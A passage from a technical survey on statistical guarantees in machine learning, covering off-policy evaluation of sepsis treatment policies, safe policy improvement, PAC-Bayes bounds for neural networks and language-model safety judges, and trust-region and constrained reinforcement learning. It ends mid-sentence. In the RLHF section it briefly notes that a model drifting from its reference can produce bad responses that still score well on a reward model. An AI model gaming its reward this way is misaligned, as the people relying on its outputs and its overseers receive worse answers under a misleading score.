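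A small effective sample can also make a bad policy look good. Gottesman and colleagues compared several policies, and one standard estimator ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors as the best. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had needed neither treatment and were less ill to begin with. The estimate therefore reflected their milder illness more than the effect the policy would have had on other patients.

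*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is a reply by the AI Clinician's creators to another group of critics. It reports no indication that their policy favoured the least sick patients. It adds that when doctors and the policy disagree, the records provide little evidence about either, regardless of which was right. But it acknowledges that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the creators' confidence interval might be biased.

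Later clinical studies have had the same problem. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports effective samples of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274, and says these are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty. In *Smart Imitator*, the effective sample sizes of seven learned sepsis policies range from 80 to 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians' policy. The policy with the lowest estimated death rate, 11.87%, has an effective sample of 860. The paper gives that rate a margin of only ±0.01, which seems far too narrow to cover the uncertainty about how the policy would work in a hospital.

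### Approximate intervals

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use normal approximations, which give up the exact guarantee. The paper also reduces the variance of the estimate, which makes the interval narrower. Its doubly robust estimator predicts the new policy's return from a model and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model is good, the errors are small and large weights distort the estimate less. Even if the model is poor, the estimate is correct on average as long as the weights are correct.

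This helps an approximate interval more than a strict one, because a normal approximation depends on the observed spread, which the model reduces. Hoeffding's margin depends instead on the largest value the estimate could take, which still depends on the largest possible weight.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) relies on models more heavily. Its simplest method draws many new samples from the recorded trajectories, builds a model of the environment from each, and estimates the new policy's return in every model. It uses the low end of these estimates as the lower bound. Long sequences cause less trouble because the method doesn't multiply ratios, but resampling does not reveal an error that all the models share. Gottesman and colleagues found a serious error in their model of the sepsis data. It rated the learned policy so highly that, to match the rating, the policy would have had to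 prevent every death and cut the average stay by more than half.

Other methods bound a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each situation. Fitted Q-evaluation learns this function by combining each recorded reward with a prediction of the reward that would follow under the new policy. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) compared two confidence intervals for this method on Mountain Car. One came from a concentration inequality and was, according to the paper, the only provable interval then available for fitted Q-evaluation with function approximation. The other came from a bootstrap, was much tighter, and covered the true value well.

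An interval with good coverage in a simulator can still measure the wrong thing in a hospital. After finding the effective sample too small, Rhee turned to fitted Q-evaluation, which estimated that a learned policy improved on the doctors' by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration to the reward raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill a patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Neither a tighter interval nor a strict one would have exposed this error.

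Gaps in the records remain a problem in newer work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose treatments that clinicians might choose and a separate value function to pick among them. Its doubly robust estimate of the gain over clinicians is 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing candidates from a model of clinicians' behaviour does not guarantee that the records cover every treatment the policy selects. Where they don't, the estimate relies on the fitted value function.

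Approximation can also change what delta means. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives a bound whose margin is proportional to √((1 − δ)/δ), then folds this factor into a single adjustable number, λ. For returns no larger than 1, a λ of 4.4 corresponds to 95% confidence and a λ of 0.5 to 20%. Someone who picks λ because it gives good results is no longer choosing an acceptable risk. Laroche and colleagues tuned delta in the same way when they compared Thomas's policy improvement algorithm with others, and the best value they found was 0.9, which means 10% confidence.

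### Copying the old policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed an alternative without importance weights, called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It counts how often each action occurs in each situation and builds a model of the environment from the records. It then looks for the best policy in that model, but if an action occurs fewer than N times in a situation, the new policy must take it there exactly as often as the old policy did.

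Suppose the old policy takes four actions with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and only the last two have enough records. The new policy keeps the first two at 10% and 20%, and gives the remaining 70% to whichever of the other two looks better. If none of the actions has enough records, the new policy is identical to the old one. The method can thus improve some decisions without certifying a completely new policy.

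The theorem behind SPIBB limits how much worse than the old policy the new one can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than:

4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2 × S × A × 2^S / δ ) ) − estimated improvement

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return. The discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, and the policy plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For a given loss and a fixed V, the required N grows with the square of this planning horizon, which is far slower than exponential growth. However, the factor 2^S makes N grow in proportion to the number of situations. Importance sampling has no such term and also works when the number of situations is infinite.

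The experiments used much smaller thresholds than the theorem requires. Laroche and colleagues ran each test 100,000 times on a grid of 25 squares, where every move was partly random, and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from large data sets, because some actions appeared only once or twice and happened to turn out well. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 stayed safe and came close to the best possible policy on large data sets. But at that threshold and a delta of 0.05, the first term of the formula allows a loss of about 128, while returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1.

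A neural network version of SPIBB steered a simulated helicopter, using similarity between situations instead of exact counts. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, SPIBB did better on average than the old policy, while an ordinary deep learning method did worse. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs. The researchers also tried a variant that is allowed to take a rarely recorded action less often than the old policy did, but never more often. This variant has no safety proof, but it was safer in most of their tests than the version that has one.

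### A failed proof and two million visits

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) relaxed the rule that forbids changes where data are thin. Its method, Soft-SPIBB, limits the total change allowed in each situation, and changes to rarely recorded actions count more toward that limit. The paper presented the method as provably safe, and at least two later works repeated the claim.

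*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof fails because it assumes that the uncertainty about the next step is never much larger than the uncertainty about the current one. If one situation leads to any of n others with equal probability, each of those receives about 1/n of the visits, so the uncertainty there is about √n times as large. For a discount factor above 0.71, two such outcomes are enough to break the assumption. On the random problems used in the original paper, Scholl and colleagues found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout. Two of them worked at Siemens, and they cite gas turbine control as an industrial problem where learning from records avoids unsafe trials.

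They repaired the theorem by requiring the new policy's choices to look at least as good as the old policy's in every situation, judged by the recorded returns. They then tested how useful the guarantees were on Wet Chicken, a simulated problem in which a paddler tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The problem has 25 situations and 5 actions. The old policy scored 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1, and they accepted a guarantee that limited the loss to 8.

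For the original SPIBB, they calculated that this guarantee needs 1,832,114 records of an action in a situation before the algorithm may change the policy there. That figure matches a delta of 0.95, and with the intended 0.05 their formula gives about 2.07 million. Covering all 125 combinations of situation and action would take at least 258 million recorded steps, so with any realistic data set the algorithm would return the old policy. The repaired Soft-SPIBB changed its policy, but slowly. With 10,000 steps, the average of its worst 1% of runs was hardly above the old policy's score. With a million steps and a variance-based inequality, that average reached 35.4, while the guaranteed level was only 21.5. The guaranteed levels held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that they were too loose.

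DUIPI, a competing approximate method, reached 38.0 with a million steps and gave a lower bound of 37.6. It assumes that the value estimates follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them. It was also cautious, returning essentially the old policy when given 50,000 steps or fewer.

Better mathematics has reduced the amount of data required, but not enough to make it practical. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rewrote each random move among many situations as a chain of moves with two possible outcomes. This removes the factor 2^S, so the required number of records grows only with the logarithm of S, the number of situations. For a problem with 100 situations and 4 actions, where the largest return is 1, the original formula requires about 100 million records for each combination of situation and action to limit the loss to 0.1 with 90% confidence.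 The new bounds still require more than 10 million. The researchers call this infeasible and, like their predecessors, treat the threshold as a setting to tune. The tighter bounds still helped in their grid experiment, where the algorithm started improving with about half as much data.

### Staying close to what people already do

For single decisions, the more recent *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) handles missing data without a count threshold. It assumes the worst outcome wherever the old policy never took the action that the new one would take. This keeps the lower bound finite and favors policies close to the old one. The learned policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the records cover the best policy's actions. The method also requires the exact probability with which the old policy chose each action,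 which an advertising system can log but a hospital can only estimate from what its doctors did.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had similarly advised medical researchers to evaluate only policies that resemble what doctors already do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, a study of low blood pressure in intensive care, shows how much this can help. Its policies recommend treatment only where doctors have treated similar patients in different ways. Their effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and at most a few hundred patients for earlier attempts on the same data. The estimates are therefore more reliable, but such a policy cannot correct a mistake that nearly all doctors make.

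## Generalisation bounds for neural networks: when they say nothing and when they say something

A PAC bound puts an upper limit on a model's error rate using only its training data, so unlike a Seldonian algorithm, it needs no separate test set. The classical bounds are vacuous for large neural networks, which is an obvious explanation for why industry has used them so little. Since 2017 researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds, first for small image classifiers and more recently for language models, so we can now check that explanation.

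### Why counting parameters fails

The simplest PAC bound adds a margin of √(ln(M/δ)/2n) to the training error, where M is the number of models the learner could have chosen, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. A network with 471,000 32-bit parameters has 2^(32 × 471,000) possible settings, so ln M is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training examples, the margin is about 9.7, so even with zero training error the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most about 970%. Getting the margin below 1 would take more than 5 million examples.

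A finer measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the network can label in every possible way. It doesn't help much, because a neural network's VC dimension is usually at least its number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether trained networks behave as if they were much smaller than they are, by replacing the labels of training images with random ones. One experiment trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, the network got 100% of the training images and 86% of the test images right, even without any of the usual techniques against overfitting.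 With random labels, it still got 100% of the training images right, but only 9.8% of the test images, about what guessing would achieve. A larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Training on random labels used the same settings as training on the true ones and took only a little longer.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks were effectively simple, they would have failed to fit the random labels and had a high training error. The experiment also rules out any useful bound whose margin depends only on the network's design and the number of examples. Such a margin is the same for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was 90 percentage points, so the margin must be at least that large, which makes it useless for the true labels too. A useful bound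 has to depend on what the network learned from the particular data.

### A PAC-Bayes bound in full

PAC-Bayes bounds do this with two probability distributions over models: a prior (P), which the user fixes before seeing the data, and a posterior (Q), which can depend on the data in any way. For m i.i.d. training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

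true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / ( 2(m − 1) ) )

Both errors are averages over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over the same models, and measures how far training has moved Q from P. If P is spread evenly over a million models and Q over a thousand of them, the divergence is ln(1,000), or 6.9. If Q puts all its probability on one of the million, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, which is the ln M in the simplest bound. A bad choice of prior P makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

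Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiments include an example of each outcome. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and set δ to 0.025 for this part of the calculation. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 and the training error of Q was 2.8%. The margin is √((5,144 + 14.6)/109,998), or 0.217, so the true error is at most 24.5%. They used a sharper version of the theorem, which lowers this bound to 16.1%.

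They then trained a network of the same size on random labels. The divergence rose to 201,131, which makes the margin 1.35. The bound is vacuous, as it should be, because the network had learned nothing that applied to new images.

### The first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks

The divergence was small with true labels because many slightly different networks worked about equally well. Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the network's random initial weights. For the posterior, they started with a normal distribution around the trained weights, then adjusted its centre and the spread of each weight to minimise the bound. The posterior can be broad where a weight can vary without increasing the training error, and a broad posterior is closer to the prior. Langford and Caruana had used this idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

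Across six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. They apply to networks that draw new weights for each prediction, and these networks misclassified 3.2% to 3.5% of the test images. The original networks, which someone would use in practice, misclassified 1.3% to 1.8%, but the theorem does not cover them. Bounds computed from held-out images were around 3%. Dziugaite and Roy wanted to explain why deep learning works and did not present their bounds as a replacement for testing.

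### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the theory had a deeper problem than large bounds. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which finds a single margin that covers the gap between training and true error for every model in a set.

Several published bounds grew with the amount of training data in an experiment on five-layer networks, even though the test error fell. When the networks were trained on m MNIST images, the error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times the data would cut the error by almost two thirds and make the bounds nearly five times as large. These bounds depend on measures such as how far the weights move during training, and the weights moved further when there was more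 data to fit. The bounds grew most when the network updated its weights after every image, and grew less with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which uniform convergence provably fails. In outline, a classifier learns a boundary that is right almost everywhere but has tiny distortions around its training points. For each training set, there is an equally likely data set that lies entirely in the distorted regions, so the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this pairing of classifier and data, even though training would never produce it. If the classifier's true error is at most ε, the margin must be at least 1 − ε. Restricting the set to classifiers that training produces does not help. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these cases.

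The result concerns constructed examples and does not show that every bound for every network must fail. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this caveat. Nagarajan and Kolter also point out that the numerically small bounds of the time applied only to compressed, randomised or otherwise modified networks, whereas a company needs a guarantee for the model it intends to deploy. A held-out test avoids this problem because it evaluates one fixed model.

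### Counting bits

Compression bounds use a prior that favours models with short descriptions. If someone can write a model as a file of L bits, the prior gives it a probability of about 2^−L, and the divergence for that single model is about L × ln 2. Apart from a few extra bits to record the file's length, the bound becomes:

true error ≤ training error + √( ( L ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n )

The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound, so a huge network can have a small margin if it compresses well. L only has to describe what training changed, which also helps. When a company adapts an existing model, the original model counts as part of the prior, as long as nobody used the new data to build it.

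With 300,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about one percentage point for an 80-bit change and 96 points for an 800,000-bit change. The larger margin makes the bound vacuous for any model with a training error above 4%, because the bound on its true error then exceeds 100%. Even the larger change takes up only 100 kilobytes, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI.

### Token loss in language models

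Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They bounded the loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. This loss has no upper limit, so they smoothed the predictions to keep every probability above zero. They also trained the models in a highly compressible form, and obtained bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

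The compressed models used in earlier bounds wrote low-quality text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024). Those bounds also counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. The 2024 method counts tokens instead, using martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step depends on the previous ones. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so the models need less compression. The method gave non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, including the first for models that people deploy.

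A bound on token loss shows that a model has learned regularities in language that hold beyond its training text. It does not bound how often the model will invent a fact or help with a crime, so it would be a poor basis for a release decision.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, nevertheless proposes computing a bound before deployment and treating a model's adaptation as "certified safe" if the bound is below 1. Guo studied LoRA, a common way of adapting a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on, or adapter, whose rank sets its size. At rank 16, which gave 8.4 million trainable parameters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Guo reports token-level bounds of 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822 for Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The document-level bounds are all above 1 and therefore vacuous. In a comparison of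 ranks, the bound rises from 0.856 at rank 4 to 1.071 at rank 64, and Guo puts the practical limit at rank 32.

That is a very low standard. Guo divides the losses by about 10.8, so a value of 1 is roughly the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A bound of 0.918 guarantees only that the model is, on average, no more uncertain than if it were choosing at random among some 20,000 tokens. The model's reported training loss is 0.847, which is also close to random guessing, although a working Llama-2 predicts ordinary text far better than that. Either the models were very poor or the table mixes two scales. The thesis also puts the margin at about 0.18 for an example bank compliance assistant adapted on 2,000 documents, but its stated formula, √(r(d + k)/N) with r = 16, d + k = 8,192 and N = 2,000, gives 8.1. These certificates are not a sound basis for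 releasing a model.

### Task accuracy and judges' errors

Other work bounds quantities that a company would care about more. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, and bounds their average accuracy on new tasks from the same source. The tasks cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

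They first trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in the usual way. They then trained a second copy of the model to imitate the first, using a far smaller adapter with each value rounded to one of five levels. The theorem allows any method of finding a model, so only the small final adapter counts towards the margin. The second model kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy. The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 9–51% above that of the original Qwen model and within 6–11% of the second model's measured accuracy. Standard adapters on the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

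Zhu and colleagues hope for "verified specialization", in which a company trains a model on its own data and gets a guarantee of its accuracy before deploying it. Industry has at least some interest in this, since two of the three researchers are affiliated with Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, which also sponsored the work. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the tasks after deployment differ from those in training, and that nobody has shown that the necessary compression is possible for much larger models.

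*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies compression bounds to judges, which are language models that check other models' outputs. The judges in this study label a prompt, a response or both as safe or unsafe. The researchers bounded the share of wrong labels and, separately, the squared error of the judge's probabilities. They adapted five existing judges to each of four benchmarks, with between 792 and 300,567 training examples.

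Their main contribution is an even smaller adapter. In the smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained values took up only 64 bits, but the scaling factors needed to decode them took up another 512. Using one scaling factor for the whole model reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. This kind of adapter had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and error measure, while the bounds for standard LoRA adapters were vacuous in all 40. On the largest benchmark, one judge had a guaranteed error rate of at most 16.9% and a measured rate of 16.2%.

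A bound on a judge's error rate would be the most relevant of these results to a release decision, because a company that wants to filter its chatbot's answers needs to know how often the filter is wrong. But an overall error rate counts a missed dangerous answer the same as a false alarm, even though the two have very different consequences. The bound also covers only one fixed source of prompts and responses, so if the chatbot, its instructions or its users change, the company has to label new examples and compute the bound again.

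### The same guarantee from a test set

The table uses Lamb and colleagues' results to compare a training-set bound with a plain held-out test for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the smallest of their judges. The last column is calculated from their published error rates using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, with a correction for the six versions of the standard adapter they tried.

| Benchmark (training / test examples) | Small adapter: measured error | Small adapter: training-set bound | Standard adapter: measured error | Standard adapter: held-out bound |
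|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (792 / 196) | 16.8% | 36.7% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation (1,344 / 336) | 15.8% | 25.8% | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Aegis (28,984 / 1,925) | 17.7% | 18.6% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| BeaverTails (300,567 / 33,396) | 16.8% | 17.4% | 14.6% | 15.4% |

The held-out bound is lower on every benchmark and applies to a better judge. On Egida, the small adapter makes almost twice as many errors as the standard one, so a company that insisted on a training-set bound would be choosing a worse filter. The comparison slightly favours the held-out test, which uses additional labelled examples, but adding Egida's 196 test examples to the training data would probably lower the 36.7% by only about two points.

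Zhu and colleagues' results lead to the same conclusion. If they had set aside 4,096 of their 456,285 mathematics problems, less than 1%, Hoeffding's margin would have been 1.9 percentage points, and they could have applied it to the first, more accurate model without compressing it. Their own bound loses 2.2 points just from estimating the training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. They also note that with labelled data from a new source, which played no part in choosing the model, the compression term disappears and only a Hoeffding margin remains, as in an ordinary held-out test.

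The vacuousness of training-set bounds can therefore explain why companies did not use them, but not why companies rarely state any guarantees about error rates. Hoeffding's inequality gives a useful bound on the error rate of any fixed model, however large, from a few hundred independent test examples. Training-set bounds have improved a great deal since 2017 but have not overtaken this test-set bound. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

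### What a training-set bound adds

Defenders of these bounds have two main arguments, the first being that all the data can go into training. Lamb and colleagues argue that this matters for safety judges because labelled examples are scarce. They compared training-set bounds with held-out bounds, setting aside different shares of the training data for testing. With very small test sets, the training-set bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three percentage points of each other. Ten per cent of Egida's training data is only 79 examples, so the advantage is limited to companies that cannot spare or label even a hundred or so.

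A PAC-Bayes bound also holds for every posterior at once, so a team can compare many models on the same data and keep the best without invalidating the guarantee. A test set allows this too if the team chooses the candidates in advance and applies the standard correction for several candidates, which loosens the bound slightly.

Bounds can also help explain why a model works, whereas a test score only measures how well it works. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) calls PAC-Bayes bounds one of the most effective theoretical tools for studying generalisation in deep learning, and says they support the view that large, flexible models do well on new data because training favours simpler, more compressible solutions. Dziugaite and Roy's experiment fits this view, since the divergence was about 39 times as large for random labels as for true ones. So does Lotfi and colleagues'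 finding that larger language models are more compressible.

The evidence from judges is weaker than it looks. Lamb and colleagues found that the tightness of a bound depends more on the length of the adapter's description than on the size of the judge. Much of this result follows from the arithmetic, because the formula includes description length but not judge size. Standard adapters had the lowest test error for every judge on every benchmark, but all their bounds were vacuous, so the theory does not yet explain why the best adapters work.

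## Trust regions and constrained reinforcement learning: what the theorems said and what the code kept

A held-out test can certify a model once training is over. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes hundreds of times during training, and one bad update can ruin it because the updated policy collects the data for the next update. Since 2002, researchers have proved bounds on the harm a single update can do. The most widely used training algorithms, including several that companies use to tune language models, descend from these bounds, but their code does not use the step sizes the proofs require.

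### The policy-improvement bound

Suppose we have run an old policy and want to predict the return of a new one. The advantage of an action is the extra return we expect from taking it once, compared with letting the old policy choose. A simple prediction, L, starts from the old policy's return and adds the average advantage of the actions the new policy would choose in the situations the old policy visits. The prediction is slightly wrong because the new policy will visit different situations.

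In 2002 Kakade and Langford bounded this error for a method called conservative policy iteration. Its new policy is a mixture that usually follows the old policy and, with a small probability α, follows a candidate instead. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, considered such mixtures unwieldy and extended the bound to any new policy:

return of new policy ≥ L − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

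Here γ is the discount factor and ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any situation. α now measures the largest change in the action probabilities in any one situation. If a policy goes from choosing two actions equally often to choosing them 60% and 40% of the time, α is 0.1.

In one of the two proofs, both policies run with the same random numbers, so that at each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate L already accounts for the first time they disagree, so its error comes only from a second disagreement. That error shrinks with α², while the possible gain shrinks only with α, so for a small enough change the gain can outweigh the error.

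An algorithm that chooses each new policy to maximize the right-hand side never makes the policy worse. Keeping the old policy would give a right-hand side equal to the old return, so the maximum is at least that high, and so is the new policy's return.

### Why the proved step is too small

Schulman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in their experiments, which makes the penalty 39,600α²ε. A change of size α can raise L by at most 200αε, because the effective horizon is 100 steps and the average advantage at each step is at most 2αε. The penalty exceeds this gain once α is above about 0.005, so an update that the theorem guarantees is an improvement can raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 50.5%. With a discount factor of 0.995, the largest guaranteed change is half as big.

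Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the steps would be very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the theorem in three ways. First, it replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of 0.01 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. (The paper calls this limit δ, but it is a step size, not a failure probability.) Second, it applies the limit to the average divergence over the situations visited, whereas the theorem uses the largest divergence in any situation. Third, it ignores errors in the estimated advantages, which the theorem assumes are exact. Kakade and Langford had included such errors in their analysis, but Schulman and colleagues left them out for simplicity. The theorem therefore does not bound the probability of failure, so even the proved version of TRPO is not a statistical guarantee in the sense that Thomas and colleagues use.

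A divergence of 0.01 allows α to reach about 0.07, which is 14 times the largest change the theorem could certify. The algorithm still taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, while a version with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. The researchers could enforce the limit in every situation only on a pole-balancing problem, where doing so gave similar results and slightly slower learning. They wrote that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", which is a claim about experiments. The code also checks each proposed step and shortens it if necessary, because without this check the algorithm occasionally took a step that wrecked the policy.

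Later descriptions have not always distinguished the theorem from the algorithm. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the improvement is theoretical and that the practical algorithm makes several approximations. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) presents the version with the average limit and credits it with a "monotonic improvement guarantee", but nobody had proved that guarantee for this version.

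### Clipping, and the penalty in language-model training

In 2017 Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI simplified the method further in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their algorithm, PPO, uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If the action turned out better than expected, the objective increases as the action becomes more likely, but only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If it turned out worse, the objective increases as the action becomes less likely, but only until the ratio falls to 0.8. For example, if a better-than-expected action had a probability of 30%, raising it above 36% doesn't increase the objective further.

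Clipping removes the incentive to go further but does not enforce a limit. All situations share the same network weights, so an update that improves behavior in one situation can push the ratio in another past 1.2. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, α could reach 0.1, about 20 times what the theorem could certify at a discount factor of 0.99. The paper proved nothing about clipping and relied on benchmark scores, which were better than those of a divergence penalty adjusted during training.

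Some implementations add a separate check on the divergence. For example, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) lists a target divergence of 0.02 alongside the usual clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) found that choices in the code, such as how to scale rewards, explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. The best way to limit an update is still an open question, and *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) proposes an alternative based on the overlap between policies.

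PPO became a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model to score well on a reward model trained on people's preferences. RLHF usually adds a second limit, a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this training:

reward − β × ln( new probability of the response / original probability )

With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points of reward. Clipping limits each update, whereas this penalty limits the total change over training. Its main purpose is to keep the language model close to the kind of text the reward model scores reliably, because a model that moves too far can produce bad responses that score well.

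The exact optimum for this objective is the policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the ideal outcome of training for a given reward model, but it gives no bound on how often the trained model will misbehave. Developers choose β by trial and error.

Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have weakened or removed the penalty. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath in 2024 and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty and raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The original reason for the penalty is also weaker here, because a program that checks a mathematical answer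 is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the program checks only the answer, so without the penalty the training has no explicit limit on how much the model's other behaviour changes. Developers chose both the old and the new values of β on practical grounds, without a supporting theorem.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The bounds so far concern only the return. Constrained reinforcement learning also limits expected costs. Its formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit, to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A policy is feasible if the expected total of each cost, usually discounted over time, is within that cost's limit.

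*Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Achiam, Held and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the policy-improvement bound to costs as well as rewards. The researchers first tightened the bound so that it depends on the average change in the policy instead of the largest one. This gave TRPO's average limit a theorem of its own, although the theorem only limits how much worse an update can make the policy. For a cost with limit d and a divergence limit D, the corresponding result for their algorithm, CPO, is:

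expected cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2D) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, in any situation, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The paper describes this as a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but the settings used in the experiments make it very loose. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a divergence limit of 0.01, the second term is about 5,629 × ε. If each step in an unsafe area incurs a cost of 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200. With a cost limit of 10, the bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 0.034.

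"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives an update that would satisfy the constraints exactly and never lower the return. Like the original update in TRPO, it relies on a penalty that is steep when the discount factor is close to 1, so its steps might be small. The paper proposes the CPO algorithm as a practical alternative.

The code for CPO uses the straight-line approximations described earlier and estimates the return and the cost from samples without a confidence margin. Both introduce errors, so an update can break the limit. When that happens, CPO takes a step that aims only to reduce the cost. In most experiments, the researchers also trained a network to predict the probability that the agent was about to enter an unsafe area, and they added this probability to the cost. They meant this to build in a margin of safety, but its size was not tied to a chosen failure probability.

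In the experiments, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a circle that extended beyond a safe zone, or for collecting apples among bombs. CPO kept safety violations close to the limit. Fixed penalties were much harder to use. When a four-legged robot ran in a circle, it violated the limit heavily with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

### One Lagrange multiplier update

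The main alternative to CPO was a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Instead of fixing the fine, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the learner maximises its return minus λ times its cost. After each batch of data, the update is:

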